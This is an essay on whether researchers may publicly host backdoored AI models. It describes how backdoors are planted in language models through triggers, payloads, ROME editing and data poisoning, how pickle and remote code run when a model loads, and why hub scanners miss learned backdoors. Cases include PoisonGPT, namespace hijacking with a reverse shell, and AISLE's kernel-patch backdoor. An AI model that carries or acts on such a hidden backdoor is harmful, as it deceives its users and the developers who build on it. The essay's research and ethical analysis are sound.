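# Publicly Hosting Live Backdoored Models as Demonstrations: Ethics and Disclosure Norms

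## What a live backdoored model is, and the choices open to a researcher who has built one

A backdoored model is an AI model that someone has altered to work normally until a chosen condition appears, and then do something its user never asked for. Security researchers build such models to show that the attack is possible and that existing defences miss it. Some researchers only describe the result in a paper. Others have put a working copy on a public site, where anyone can download it, arguing that nothing less proves the danger. Whether this is ethical is a question similar to older disputes in computer security about publishing working exploits, and the answer depends a good deal on how people share and load models.

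### How people share and fetch models

A neural network has an architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations, and weights, the numbers set during training, often billions of them. A checkpoint is a saved file of those weights that others can load and run. People share checkpoints on model hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading models and datasets. Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub, counts more than two million models there. Each model has its own repository, a version-controlled folder that holds the weights, configuration files and any code the model needs.

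The front page of a repository is its model card, which Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes as a plain text file that should cover the model, its intended uses and limits, its training data and its test results. The uploader writes the card, but cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. Cards tend to be short. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models on the hub have in common, found a median of 451 words for models with many downloads and about 230 to 240 for unpopular ones.

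A developer can use a model without opening its card at all. Every model has a two-part identifier made of the account's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, give the invented example AIOrg/Translator_v1. With that identifier, one line of Python is enough:

`model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1")`

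Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the software library loads a model: it downloads the configuration and weights from the hub, builds a network with random weights, and replaces those with the downloaded ones. The library doesn't display the model card at any step. Once a program includes the line of code that loads the model, it requests the same model name from the hub on each new machine that runs it, even if the machine's owner has never heard of the hub. A developer can tie that line to a fixed revision of the repository to avoid unnoticed changes, but the library does not require this.

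Public code gives some indirect evidence that developers do little to check the models they use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined 1,156 Python files, from 817 public projects, that name models a security database had flagged as unsafe. They looked for recurring patterns in how the files handle those models and found no pattern that included a step to verify where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

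### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only under a chosen condition called the trigger. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload.

Suppose a researcher trains a recipe assistant a little further on ordinary cooking questions, plus some examples where the question contains the word "marzipan" and the answer ends with "TEST MARKER 7". The finished model answers questions about soup and bread as it did before. When a user asks for a marzipan cake recipe, it gives a sound one and then prints the marker. The word "marzipan" is the trigger, and the marker is the payload. This payload is inert because it does no damage and only shows that the backdoor fired. The same method could train the model to leave nuts out of its allergy warnings.

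Let *f* be the original model and *g* the backdoored one. The output *g*(*x*) is about as good as *f*(*x*) unless the input *x* contains the trigger, in which case *g*(*x*) contains the payload. Researchers therefore report both the model's quality on clean inputs and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports success rates above 90 percent for backdoors planted by injecting a little text during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests.

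A backdoor is hard to find because the model performs well on clean inputs, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that works normally. This matters a great deal for the ethics of a public upload, because a downloader is unlikely to find the backdoor alone if the researcher chooses not to disclose it.

### Code that runs on loading, and behaviour learned in the weights

People use the phrase "malicious model" for two different attacks. One is load-time code, which is hidden in a model file, runs when someone opens the file, and targets the machine. The file usually uses pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order as it reads the file. One kind of instruction imports a function and another calls it, so whoever made the file can import and call `exec`, a function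 that runs any text as a program. In the documentation's example, the planted instruction prints a taunt, and the file then loads its data as usual. An attacker would replace the taunt with a command that connects to his own server, and would control the machine before anyone used the model.

A model repository can also run code on a user's machine without using pickle. Some models need their own Python code to run, and a user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` lets the repository supply it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that this code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

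Behaviour learned in a model's weights does not tamper with the computer that runs the model. The recipe assistant's marzipan habit is stored as slightly different numbers in the same tables as everything else the model has learned, and loading them runs no unusual code. Any harm comes through the model's answers, when a reader believes a false statement or a programmer pastes an insecure line of code into a product.

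File scanners look for code that runs when a model is loaded. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time an uploader changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*, and lists the functions that each pickle imports. It also shows results from outside companies such as JFrog, whose scanner examines code inside model files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A checkpoint in the safetensors format stores the model's numbers without executable instructions, so these tools find nothing in it. The format stops pickle attacks, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* observes that it does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself. Protect AI, another of the hub's scanning partners, has a threat category called "backdoor". As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, so it does not include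 behaviour learned in training.

Scanners have gaps even for load-time code. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded exploits for flaws they had found in two widely used loading libraries. Two of the exploits were in a format that none of the hub's scanners supported, and the hub labelled both files "Safe". The researchers also surveyed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, and 39 said that built-in scanning on a hub would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contact, but the result suggests that scans reassure many users more than they should. If a researcher uploads a model with a learned backdoor, the hub may well label it "Safe" too.

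A few attacks fit neither description. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers hid a backdoor in the chat template, a short piece of text that ships with a model and formats the conversation before the model reads it. They uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, recorded that a completed scan of one raised no warning, and later removed them all.

### The release choices, from least to most exposure

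A researcher who has built a working backdoored model has to decide how much of it to release. The options below are ordered by how easily someone unaware of the backdoor could end up running the model.

1. Paper only. The researcher describes the method and the results and keeps everything else private. Nobody can run the model, and readers have to take the measurements on trust.
2. Paper and code. Other people can now rebuild the model and check the claims. So can an attacker, with a payload of his own choosing, but nobody will come across a finished backdoored model by accident.
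3. A hosted chat demo without weights. Visitors type to the model through a web page while the file stays on a server that the researcher can switch off. Hugging Face offers hosting for such pages under the name Spaces.
4. Weights on request. The researcher sends the file to people who write in and explain what they want it for.
5. Gated weights. The file is on the hub, which releases it only to users who accept conditions or whom the researcher approves.
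6. Openly labelled public weights. Anyone can download the file, and the card discloses the backdoor. BadSeek, a coding model from 2025, took this form.
7. Unlabelled public weights. The file is the same, but the card is missing or describes an ordinary model.
8. Unlabelled weights under another organisation's name. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, used an account name one letter away from that of the research group EleutherAI.

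A live upload is a working backdoored checkpoint that the public can download. It is also a hidden demonstration if the researcher does not tell the people who download it about the backdoor.

Saraf and Balassiano found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its exact name. They looked for models that Google's cloud service Vertex AI still offered after the owners had deleted their accounts, registered one of those owners' names and uploaded a model under the old title. The model contained a reverse shell, which gives a remote operator control of the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container that hosted it. They repeated the demonstration on a Microsoft service. Once they had made their point, they removed the backdoor from the repository used in the Google demonstration. They say that until then, any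 deployment of the original model would have loaded theirs instead.

The list is not ordered by how much each choice helps an attacker. Published training code may help a competent attacker more than a gated checkpoint with an inert payload. The list also doesn't cover every form of restraint. For example, in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security research company Trail of Bits described a malicious pickle file that was uploaded to a test repository on Hugging Face and that the scanners missed, but it withheld the name of the import the file relied on.

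Labelled and unlabelled weights also differ less than the list suggests. A warning on the model card protects people who visit the page, but a program that downloads the model by name bypasses it unless the uploader has put the warning in the name.

### Who is affected

Siddiq and colleagues describe hubs as a web of trust among the people who make models, the platforms that host them and the people who use them. A backdoored demonstration also affects others. The researcher gains a publication but risks their account and reputation. The hub has to decide whether to leave the file up, and its users may trust it less afterwards. If the researcher has used another organisation's name, that organisation gets blamed for a model it did not make. Anyone who downloads the model runs one that differs from its description.

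The downloader's own users never chose the model and have no model card to read. Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of how many such users there could be. Of 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face, 3,757 appeared by name in public code, in 21,313 places across 5,040 projects. The flagged models were also the base for 419 other models and were used in 1,239 browser apps on the hub. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, was in 449 projects and 82 apps, and other people had built 24 new models on it. The warnings stayed on the original model pages.

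These figures measure reach, not the number of victims. The most frequently named model was one of Hugging Face's own test files, which developers use mainly in automated testing. The researchers compared the warnings on 289 models with how developers used them, and those warnings concerned unsafe loading or unsafe operations at run time, not backdoors. A learned backdoor might also fade with further training. But the study does show that a model's name can spread far beyond the page that carries the warning, and the same could happen with a demonstration left online.

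Finally, unlabelled research models take up defenders' time. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that runs when the model is loaded, which the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. An analyst who finds such a model must take the file apart before knowing whether a criminal or an academic uploaded it. A clear label on research models would save most of that time.

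The question about any such demonstration is which of the eight release choices is justified, for which payload, and after telling whom. These parts depend on one another. An unlabelled model that prints a test marker may confuse a stranger for an afternoon, but a reverse shell can give an attacker control of the machine of someone whose program fetched it by name, even if the repository is openly labelled. Digregorio and colleagues obtained explicit permission from Hugging Face before they uploaded exploits that open a command shell, but a hub's permission does not by itself inform anyone who downloads the file.

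## Hidden demonstrations: whether researchers may deceive the people who download

The best-known hidden demonstration is PoisonGPT. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a company building a tool to prove where AI models come from, published a doctored language model on Hugging Face under a name almost identical to that of a well-known research group. The company wanted to warn people about poisoned models, but it didn't tell the people who downloaded this one that it was poisoned.

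### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT*, the company's own account, describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method that rewrites a single association in a trained model's weights and leaves the others largely unchanged. The edit took a few lines of code, in which they supplied a subject, "first man who landed on the moon", and the answer they wanted, Yuri Gagarin. When asked who first set foot on the moon (the trigger), the edited model named Gagarin (the payload). It answered other questions much as before.

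They ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, to show that testing would miss the change, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1 percent. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because ToxiGen is unlikely to test claims about the moon. The result shows only that the edit did little damage elsewhere. A test of historical facts might have exposed the edit.

They uploaded the model to a new account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It did not disclose that the company had rigged the model to give a false answer. A careful reader would have known that the account was a lookalike but not what was wrong with the model. Someone who used a program to fetch the model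 by name would have seen neither fact.

People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its terms of service. Huynh and Hardouin attribute the takedown to their own public admission that the model was malicious, which implies that no scan had found it. Tech Newsday covered the episode on 12 July in *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023).

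Mithril Security then moved the model to its own account and told readers to download it from there. Its page on the hub lists the model as "gpt-j-6B", the same title as the original. The move ended the impersonation, but the title still didn't show that the model had been edited. Another repository on the page, last changed on 1 July 2023, is titled "falcon-7b-backdoor". Programmers have to type the word "backdoor" to load that model, so the company evidently knew how to put a warning where they would see it.

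Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy". She agreed that the origin of models is a key issue and that current ways of examining them can miss important behaviour. But she said Mithril's framing worked "as an advertisement for their company", and that Hugging Face already had procedures to limit the reach of such an event.

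Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, defended the upload, saying he was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a product or had dropped the "h" by accident. He said the company had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload because the model was mostly an educational example with little impact. He did concede that more coordination on the article's release would have been useful "to properly market our findings", but that was a point about publicity, with no benefit to the people who downloaded the model.

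### The defence, premise by premise

Huynh never made a formal argument, but his blog post and his answers to Vice together imply one: people will not take poisoned models seriously until they see one work, only an unannounced upload can show that, and the harm from one wrong answer about the moon is trivial, so the deception is justified.

The most plausible part of the argument is that the public needs a visible example. People who would never read a paper on model editing can understand a chatbot that gets the moon landing wrong. But Mithril's post also linked to a hosted chat demo, where anyone could ask about the moon landing and see the false answer. Readers convinced by the demo didn't need a file on a lookalike account.

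Whether the upload had to be unannounced depends on what it was supposed to prove. Mithril showed on its own computers that an edited model can score as well as the original. An honestly labelled upload would also have shown that the hub's file scanners accept such a model, since they check for code, not false information. Deceiving strangers was necessary only to prove that developers would download a model from a misspelled account and build on it. Mithril collected no such proof. A download counter does not record who downloaded a file or what they believed about it.

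Huynh cannot claim both that the upload was harmless because the downloaders knew about the backdoor and that it showed people can be fooled. If they all knew, the upload fooled nobody, and if some did not, those people ran a rigged model without agreeing to it.

Researchers have also shown that an attack is feasible without carrying it out. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the large image collections that developers use to train AI models. In one of their attacks, the content behind a web link changes after the dataset's compilers have viewed it, so later downloaders receive something different. They showed how they could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for 60 dollars. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easier to prove from outside that someone can control part of a dataset than that developers are careless. But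 the study refutes the general claim that only a live attack counts as proof.

On harm, Huynh has a fair point about the payload. A false belief about Gagarin is unlikely to injure anybody, and there is nothing wrong with using a small payload to prove a large danger. Still, the example in his company's own post is a school that builds a history tutor on the poisoned model, and a student who gets the moon landing wrong in that setting has suffered a small harm of exactly the kind the post warns about. The estimate also leaves out everyone except the downloaders. EleutherAI had its name borrowed for a model that lies, and Hugging Face's moderators had to deal with it. (How to estimate such harms before an upload is a separate question, which depends on the payload and the likely reach.)

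The impersonation is the hardest part to justify because it wronged someone else the most and, by Huynh and Hardouin's own account, proved very little. They call the lookalike name an optional step in the attack and add that it is easy to defend against because it relies on a typing error.

Mithril also stood to gain from the alarm. Near the top of its post, it introduces AICert, its planned tool for cryptographic proof of a model's origin, and it ends by inviting readers to join the waiting list. A commercial motive does not make the finding false, and Tousignant accepted that the underlying problem is real. Hugging Face also had an interest in making its procedures look adequate. Mithril's motive matters because the company decided for itself that the upload was necessary and the harm small, and it would have been hard for it to judge either question neutrally. It is also doubtful that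 AICert would have helped in the case Mithril staged, since a developer who overlooks a missing letter in the account name may also overlook a missing certificate.

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) advises researchers to write down any interest they have in the result of an ethical decision, and suggests they could include the list in their paper. Mithril's interest was plain to anyone who read its blog, but people who found the model on the hub had no reason to think about it.

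But even if the demonstration was necessary and the harm negligible, it would not follow that the company was justified in deceiving people. Two researchers in Minnesota relied on much the same inference three years earlier, and it went badly.

### The hypocrite commits

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor there, tested whether an outsider could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers for review. In their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu named patches that look helpful but introduce a serious problem "hypocrite commits".

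The researchers used an analysis tool to find three places in the kernel where a vulnerability was nearly complete, and three real minor bugs nearby. For each place, they wrote a patch that would fix the minor bug and also supply what the vulnerability lacked. They sent the patches from accounts with invented names.

Sources differ on the number of patches. The university counted four between 9 and 21 August, one of them valid, according to a passage the kernel developer Kees Cook quoted in his mailing-list reply to its apology (Cook, 2021). The timeline from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which Machek (2021) quoted on the same list, starts on 4 August. A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* gives five patches from two accounts.

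The researchers did take precautions, and no Linux user ran a flaw that the experiment had planted. The University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* states that the faulty patches stayed in email exchanges and never entered any branch of Linux. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the advisory board's later review also found none of the faulty code in the main kernel.

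Objections began in November 2020, when one of the researchers announced on Twitter that a leading security conference had accepted the paper. Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security researchers then objected in a letter to the conference chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on human subjects, the open-source developers who reviewed the patches.

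The researchers sent out the patches before the university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people, had seen the study. The board later reviewed the study and concluded that it was not human-subjects research. Kohno and colleagues write that both the researchers and the board missed the study's connection to human subjects, and that the researchers misjudged how people would see an experiment on a live project.

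The dispute became public in April 2021, when another batch of poor patches arrived from the University of Minnesota. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, assumed they were part of the same research and banned the university from contributing. The computer science department immediately suspended the research, as announced in the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). A day later, the advisory board said the newer patches appeared to be in good faith. Part of the anger was therefore over patches that were not part of the hypocrite-commits study, though by then nobody could easily tell which of the university's patches to trust.

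The Linux Foundation asked for a full list of the faulty patches and for the paper to be withdrawn. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew it. Readers discussing LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the Linux Technical Advisory Board thanked 85 developers for re-reviewing the university's earlier contributions. The board also wanted the university to review patches internally before sending them. Mott's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* quotes the board's warning that the university's patches would meet "a chilly reception" until it did. In May, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the department's own project "inappropriately designed".

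PoisonGPT resembles this case in the ways that embarrassed Minnesota. Both teams used an invented identity and decided on their own that the people they deceived would not mind much, or would not be much affected. Both did almost no technical damage, and most of the harm fell on people who had to clean up and could no longer accept a name without checking it.

The Minnesota study used maintainers' reactions as its data, which makes it fairly clear that they were research subjects. Mithril learned nothing about its downloaders except how often they clicked, so they look more like bystanders. But the Minnesota study had a better reason for secrecy, because a reviewer who expects a fake patch will look harder, which would spoil the experiment. Nobody at Hugging Face checks a model's factual accuracy before publication, so Mithril had no reviewer whom an announcement could have alerted.

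However, Minnesota's design was the safer of the two for the public. A patch reaches users only after several further steps, and the researchers could withdraw it even after a reviewer had approved it. A hub publishes a model as soon as the upload finishes. Wu and Lu also knew exactly whom they had deceived, because those people had answered their emails. Kernel developers still condemned them, which suggests that preventing technical harm would not have been enough to satisfy the developers.

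A stranger who downloads a rigged model is in the same position whether a company or a university paid for it. A commenter at LWN, who identified himself as one of the researchers behind the complaint, did argue that publicly funded science must meet a higher standard than private business. That difference may explain why no ethics board looked at PoisonGPT.

### Consent and fairness under the Menlo Report

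The US Department of Homeland Security published the *Menlo Report*, an ethics framework for computer security, in 2012. It adopts the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice from the Belmont Report, the 1970s document behind American rules for experiments on people, and adds respect for law and public interest. Kohno and colleagues point out that it extends respect to people in general, not just research subjects, because work on live systems can affect users who never joined a study. The framework therefore covers people who download a backdoored model, even if researchers call them bystanders.

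In practice, respect for persons means finding out whom the research affects and getting their informed consent. Mithril gave visitors a partial warning that something unusual was going on. Someone who reads "for research only" and downloads the model anyway has accepted some risk. But research-only labels are common on ordinary models, and nobody can consent to a hidden falsehood that the notice doesn't mention. Users of a chatbot built on the model would not have seen the notice at all.

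Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should weigh risks against benefits and reduce the risks they can. Mithril could have removed most of the risk by adding a sentence to the page and using a different account name, though this might also have reduced the benefits. In the post's subtitle, the company boasts of how it "hid" the model, and the story probably spread further because of that word. Publicity can benefit the public when it leads people to check what they load, but it also benefited the company, and an ethical assessment would need to separate the two.

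Justice concerns how burdens and benefits are distributed, and PoisonGPT does poorly by that measure. The demonstration burdened EleutherAI and the hub's moderators, while its most direct benefit, a list of interested customers, went to Mithril. The Minnesota case was less one-sided in one respect, since kernel maintainers might have learned something about their own review process, but they did not get to decide whether that was worth their time.

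The fourth principle covers legal compliance and openness about methods. Mithril broke the hub's terms but was very open afterwards. Bit by Bit's *Respect for Law and Public Interest* suggests that researchers test their openness by asking whether they would be comfortable seeing their procedures on the front page of their home-town newspaper. This test works for people who would rather avoid attention, but it is nearly useless for a company seeking press coverage.

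### Weighing outcomes, and respecting duties

Kohno and colleagues describe two ways of reasoning that security researchers often mix without noticing. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, while deontologists ask what people owe one another, whatever the results. Kohno and colleagues apply both approaches to invented dilemmas, such as whether to study stolen data. They do not judge PoisonGPT, but the approaches fit that case well.

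Kohno and colleagues define consequentialism as the view that an action is right when no available alternative has better consequences, so doing more good than harm is not enough. The release of PoisonGPT therefore has to be compared with releasing an openly labelled copy of the model, with the same blog post and chat demo. The hidden release would have had better consequences only if the secrecy itself produced a public benefit larger than the distrust it caused. That is possible, but Mithril gave no evidence of it, and its chief executive's belief that nobody was fooled suggests otherwise.

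Consequentialists can judge researchers by what actually happened or by what was likely to happen when they acted. Kohno and colleagues illustrate the difference with a research team whose scan of the internet could crash the devices it reaches. In one variant, the scan crashes insulin pumps in hospitals, and the researchers had gone ahead because they believed society would benefit. In another, they knew the risk but wanted a publication. In a third, they had the same knowledge and motive, but by chance nothing crashed. A conference committee would have to decide whether the lucky team deserves different treatment.

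For a false fact about the moon, the actual and the likely harm were both small, so judging by either gives the same answer. With a more harmful payload, the answers could easily differ. A hidden model that inserts insecure code and gets 40 downloads, none of them in a product, has done little damage. But its author had no control over whether it would get 40 downloads or 40,000, so the low number does not show that the decision was a good one.

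Kohno and colleagues mention rule utilitarianism, which judges an action by whether it follows the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it, but they leave it out of their analyses. It may be the most useful version of utilitarianism for judging hidden uploads. If anyone could publish a secretly rigged model as long as they meant well and believed the payload was mild, attackers would claim to be researchers whenever they were caught. Defenders would waste time on harmless files, and some researchers would be wrong about what is mild. A hub could not enforce such a rule because it cannot see uploaders' intentions.

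The duty-based reading is stricter. Kohno and colleagues apply Immanuel Kant's principle that one must treat people as ends and never purely as means. In their stolen-data case, researchers want to use leaked job applications to expose a biased hiring system, although the applicants have asked for the data to be deleted. Under this principle, the benefit to future applicants does not excuse using the present ones. A downloader who unknowingly runs a backdoored model is in a similar position, because the researchers are using that person to teach others caution.

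Kant also asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. Kohno and colleagues apply this test to a reviewer who breaks a promise of confidentiality, and argue that peer review could not exist if reviewers did so whenever it seemed useful. Similarly, if researchers described models falsely whenever that helped to prove a point about trust, nobody would believe the descriptions on model pages. The demonstration would then deceive nobody, since it works only because most other uploaders are honest.

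Kohno and colleagues admit that they simplified here by treating duties as absolute. Many philosophers hold that a duty can give way to a more pressing one, and a defender of PoisonGPT could say that the duty to warn millions of users outweighs the duty to be honest with 40 of them. This is the best duty-based argument available to Mithril, but it requires the two duties to conflict, and the company could have fulfilled both by openly labelling the model.

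### Whether telling people afterwards is enough

Research ethics does allow some deception. Under the usual terms, as the LWN commenter described them, an independent committee may permit a study without consent when asking for it would defeat research of overriding public interest, but the committee must supervise closely. Researchers normally debrief participants afterward, explaining what they did and why. This restores part of the choice that the deception took away, because people can then correct a false belief or withdraw their data.

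The field cannot assume that its research is independently supervised. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and found "alarming gaps" in how they handled minimising harm and disclosing flaws. They compare much of this work to "gray hat" hacking, in which people enter others' systems without permission to improve security. Such researchers usually have no mandate from the organisations they test and are not directly accountable to the people a failure would affect most.

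One LWN reader thought the outrage over Minnesota was overblown and gave the example of phishing tests, in which an employer sends staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Another replied that someone senior has approved such a test and that employees have usually accepted monitoring in order to use the company's systems. The employer also has a list of everyone who received the email and can debrief them afterwards, whereas someone who uploads a model to a public hub has no equivalent list.

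Mithril could publish a blog post and hope that the people affected read it. The takedown helped a little, since a program that requested the disabled repository would get an error, but a machine that had already saved the file could keep using it without any error. Anyone who had copied the model under another name or built a chatbot on it would have had to trace their copy or chatbot back to Mithril's model themselves, and the chatbot's users had no way to do that.

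*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), an anonymous blog post from May 2026, describes a harder case, but it is an unverified self-report and may be invented. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* is a copy of the post under an online outlet's name, so it does not confirm the account. The post does not link to the dataset, and its illustration is an AI-generated mock-up. It also claims that the hub does not scan datasets for malicious code. This fits poorly with Hugging Face's documentation, which describes a malware scan of every file, although such a scan might well ignore code samples stored as text.

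The author claims to have uploaded 1,050 short Python programs in October 2025 as training data for coding models. Fifty contained a function that ran its input as a system command whenever the input included a certain comment. The page falsely described the collection as filtered and ready for use. The author counted 2,400 downloads by the end of March. The author reported the collection in April, and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours. When asked to notify the people who had downloaded it, Hugging Face allegedly answered that it had no way to do so.

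The author trained no model on the poisoned data, so the post doesn't show that the poison would have worked. The exercise is still ethically worse than PoisonGPT, because the payload was dangerous and not merely false, and a developer might have trained a model on the data and passed it on. The author calls the exercise "a test of infrastructure, not a test of users", but offers a count of users' downloads as evidence. Its length is also hard to excuse. By the end of October, the dataset had supposedly been online without objection and had 120 downloads, which was enough to make the point. Keeping it online for another five months exposed up to 2,280 more people without producing a new finding.

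The ending, invented or not, shows a practical problem with debriefing. Removing the dataset stopped new downloads, but it also removed the one page where earlier users might have looked for an explanation. Before reporting the dataset, the author could have replaced the data with a notice and kept it up for as long as the poisoned version had been online, though only people who came back would have seen it.

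Deceiving people and debriefing them afterward is easier to defend when the researcher can identify everyone involved. A company could ask its developers to agree to occasional security tests, place a rigged model with an inert payload in its internal collection, and see who loads it without checking. An outside committee could approve the plan, and the researchers could tell each person the truth the same week and delete every copy. Such a study would be smaller than a public upload and might not represent developers in general, but it would produce a record of who loaded the model without knowing what was in it, which PoisonGPT lacked.

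## Whether a live upload is needed, and what harm it risks

Labelling a backdoored model honestly avoids deceiving people, but uploading it still exposes some of them to the backdoor, because programs load models without showing anyone the model card. An honest label is therefore not enough to justify a public upload. The upload also has to achieve something that a more limited release would not, and that benefit has to be worth the risk.

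### What a live upload adds

A live upload can draw public attention, prove that a hub's checks let the model through, allow independent replication, and provide test material for people who build defences. These benefits are real, but each may also be available from a less exposed release. The fair comparison is with such a release, since hardly anyone proposes that researchers publish nothing.

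Mithril Security got attention for PoisonGPT, but its hosted chat demo already let readers see the false answer. The upload made it a better news story, since a poisoned model on a popular site is more alarming than one on a researcher's own computer. The story may have reached more people for that reason, though Mithril gave no evidence that any of them then checked the models they load.

Researchers studying load-time code can test much of a hub's scanning on their own machines. Picklescan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, is open source, as JFrog notes, and so is ModelScan, the scanner behind the Protect AI database that Nguyen and colleagues used. The hub also runs commercial scanners, so a researcher who wants to see which label it displays has to upload the file. But the test needs only a repository with a warning in its name, and the researcher can delete it as soon as the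 result appears. Leaving the file up for months reveals nothing more about the scanner. Researchers learn even less from uploading a model whose backdoor was learned in the weights than from uploading one with load-time code, since file scanners don't check for backdoors in the weights.

Other researchers can usually replicate a backdoor from the code and training data. Lelle (2026) published both for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a study of LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights added to an existing model. A finished checkpoint is more useful when training is expensive, or when a second training run might give a different result and leave it unclear whether the original claim was wrong. Even in those cases, few people need the checkpoint, and they can ask for it.

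Defenders do need backdoored models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, and nobody can measure how well such a scanner works without models that are known to contain backdoors. A demonstration model with a secret backdoor can't be used for this until its author discloses the backdoor. Even a blind test only requires someone to give the people running the scanner a mix of clean and backdoored models without telling them which are which.

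Showing that strangers will build on a tampered model seems to be the only finding that requires uploading one publicly without disclosing the tampering. PoisonGPT's download count could not show that strangers will do this.

### AISLE's experiment

A 2026 experiment at AISLE, a security company, suggests how much a researcher can establish without an upload. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The trigger was a request to fix a security bug in a file from the Linux kernel. The models had to recognise kernel code from its context because there was no secret word. The payload was inert, a single extra line of code that writes "Hacked" to the system's log.

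Mada tested each model he validated on the same 941 requests to repair vulnerable code. Of these, 613 involved the kernel, including 463 about four files he had kept out of the training data. The other 328 covered different C projects, other operating systems, other programming languages and some real production fixes. The models added the marker to every kernel patch and to none of the others, and they repaired the bug correctly each time. Without the added training, the models never produced the marker. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30 in computing, although Mada does not make clear whether this covered one model or all five.

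These results are very clean, but they should be read with care. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, a common statistical shortcut puts the true failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. By that rule, the backdoor fires by mistake on less than about 0.9 percent of non-kernel prompts, based on 328 trials, and fails to fire on less than about 0.5 percent of kernel prompts, based on 613. But the kernel prompts are not really independent, since most of them come from just four files. The two sample patches Mada prints are short functions that look invented for the exercise but carry real kernel file paths, so the models may have learned to recognise the paths more than the code.

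Mada's post mentions no release of the weights, code or training data. He writes that he chose an inert marker so he could describe the mechanism without giving a recipe for a harmful payload. He promises a later post on catching such models.

He cites PoisonGPT as a precedent and warns of the same danger, but his evidence is better because he measured how often the payload appeared both where it should and where it shouldn't. As far as his account shows, no stranger ran any of the five models. AISLE also had a product to sell, a security platform that runs on the customer's choice of model, so a company can evidently promote its product by demonstrating a backdoor without releasing the weights.

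Because AISLE released so little, outsiders have to take its perfect scores on trust. AISLE could fix this by publishing the test prompts and letting a few outside researchers run the models, without uploading a checkpoint to a model hub.

### The argument from low cost

Mada concludes that if one person can build a backdoored model in an afternoon, so can anyone who uploads an adapter to a hub. His figures may also seem to imply that a researcher who publishes such a model gives attackers almost nothing, because they could build their own for 30 dollars.

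I think of this as an argument about attackers only, and as such it is mostly right.

Publishing a backdoored model saves attackers at most the cost of building one, and a model that prints "Hacked" is no use to them until they retrain it with their own payload. But defenders can build one for the same 30 dollars, so publication saves them just as little. The low cost therefore weakens the main objection to a release and the main reason for it about equally. It does not reduce the risk to people who download the model without knowing it is backdoored.

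The 30-dollar figure also excludes labour. Mada drew on a hand-built pool of about 10,000 training examples, some of them from AISLE's benchmark work. Someone starting from scratch would have to produce a similar collection, so published training data may save an attacker more work than a published checkpoint.

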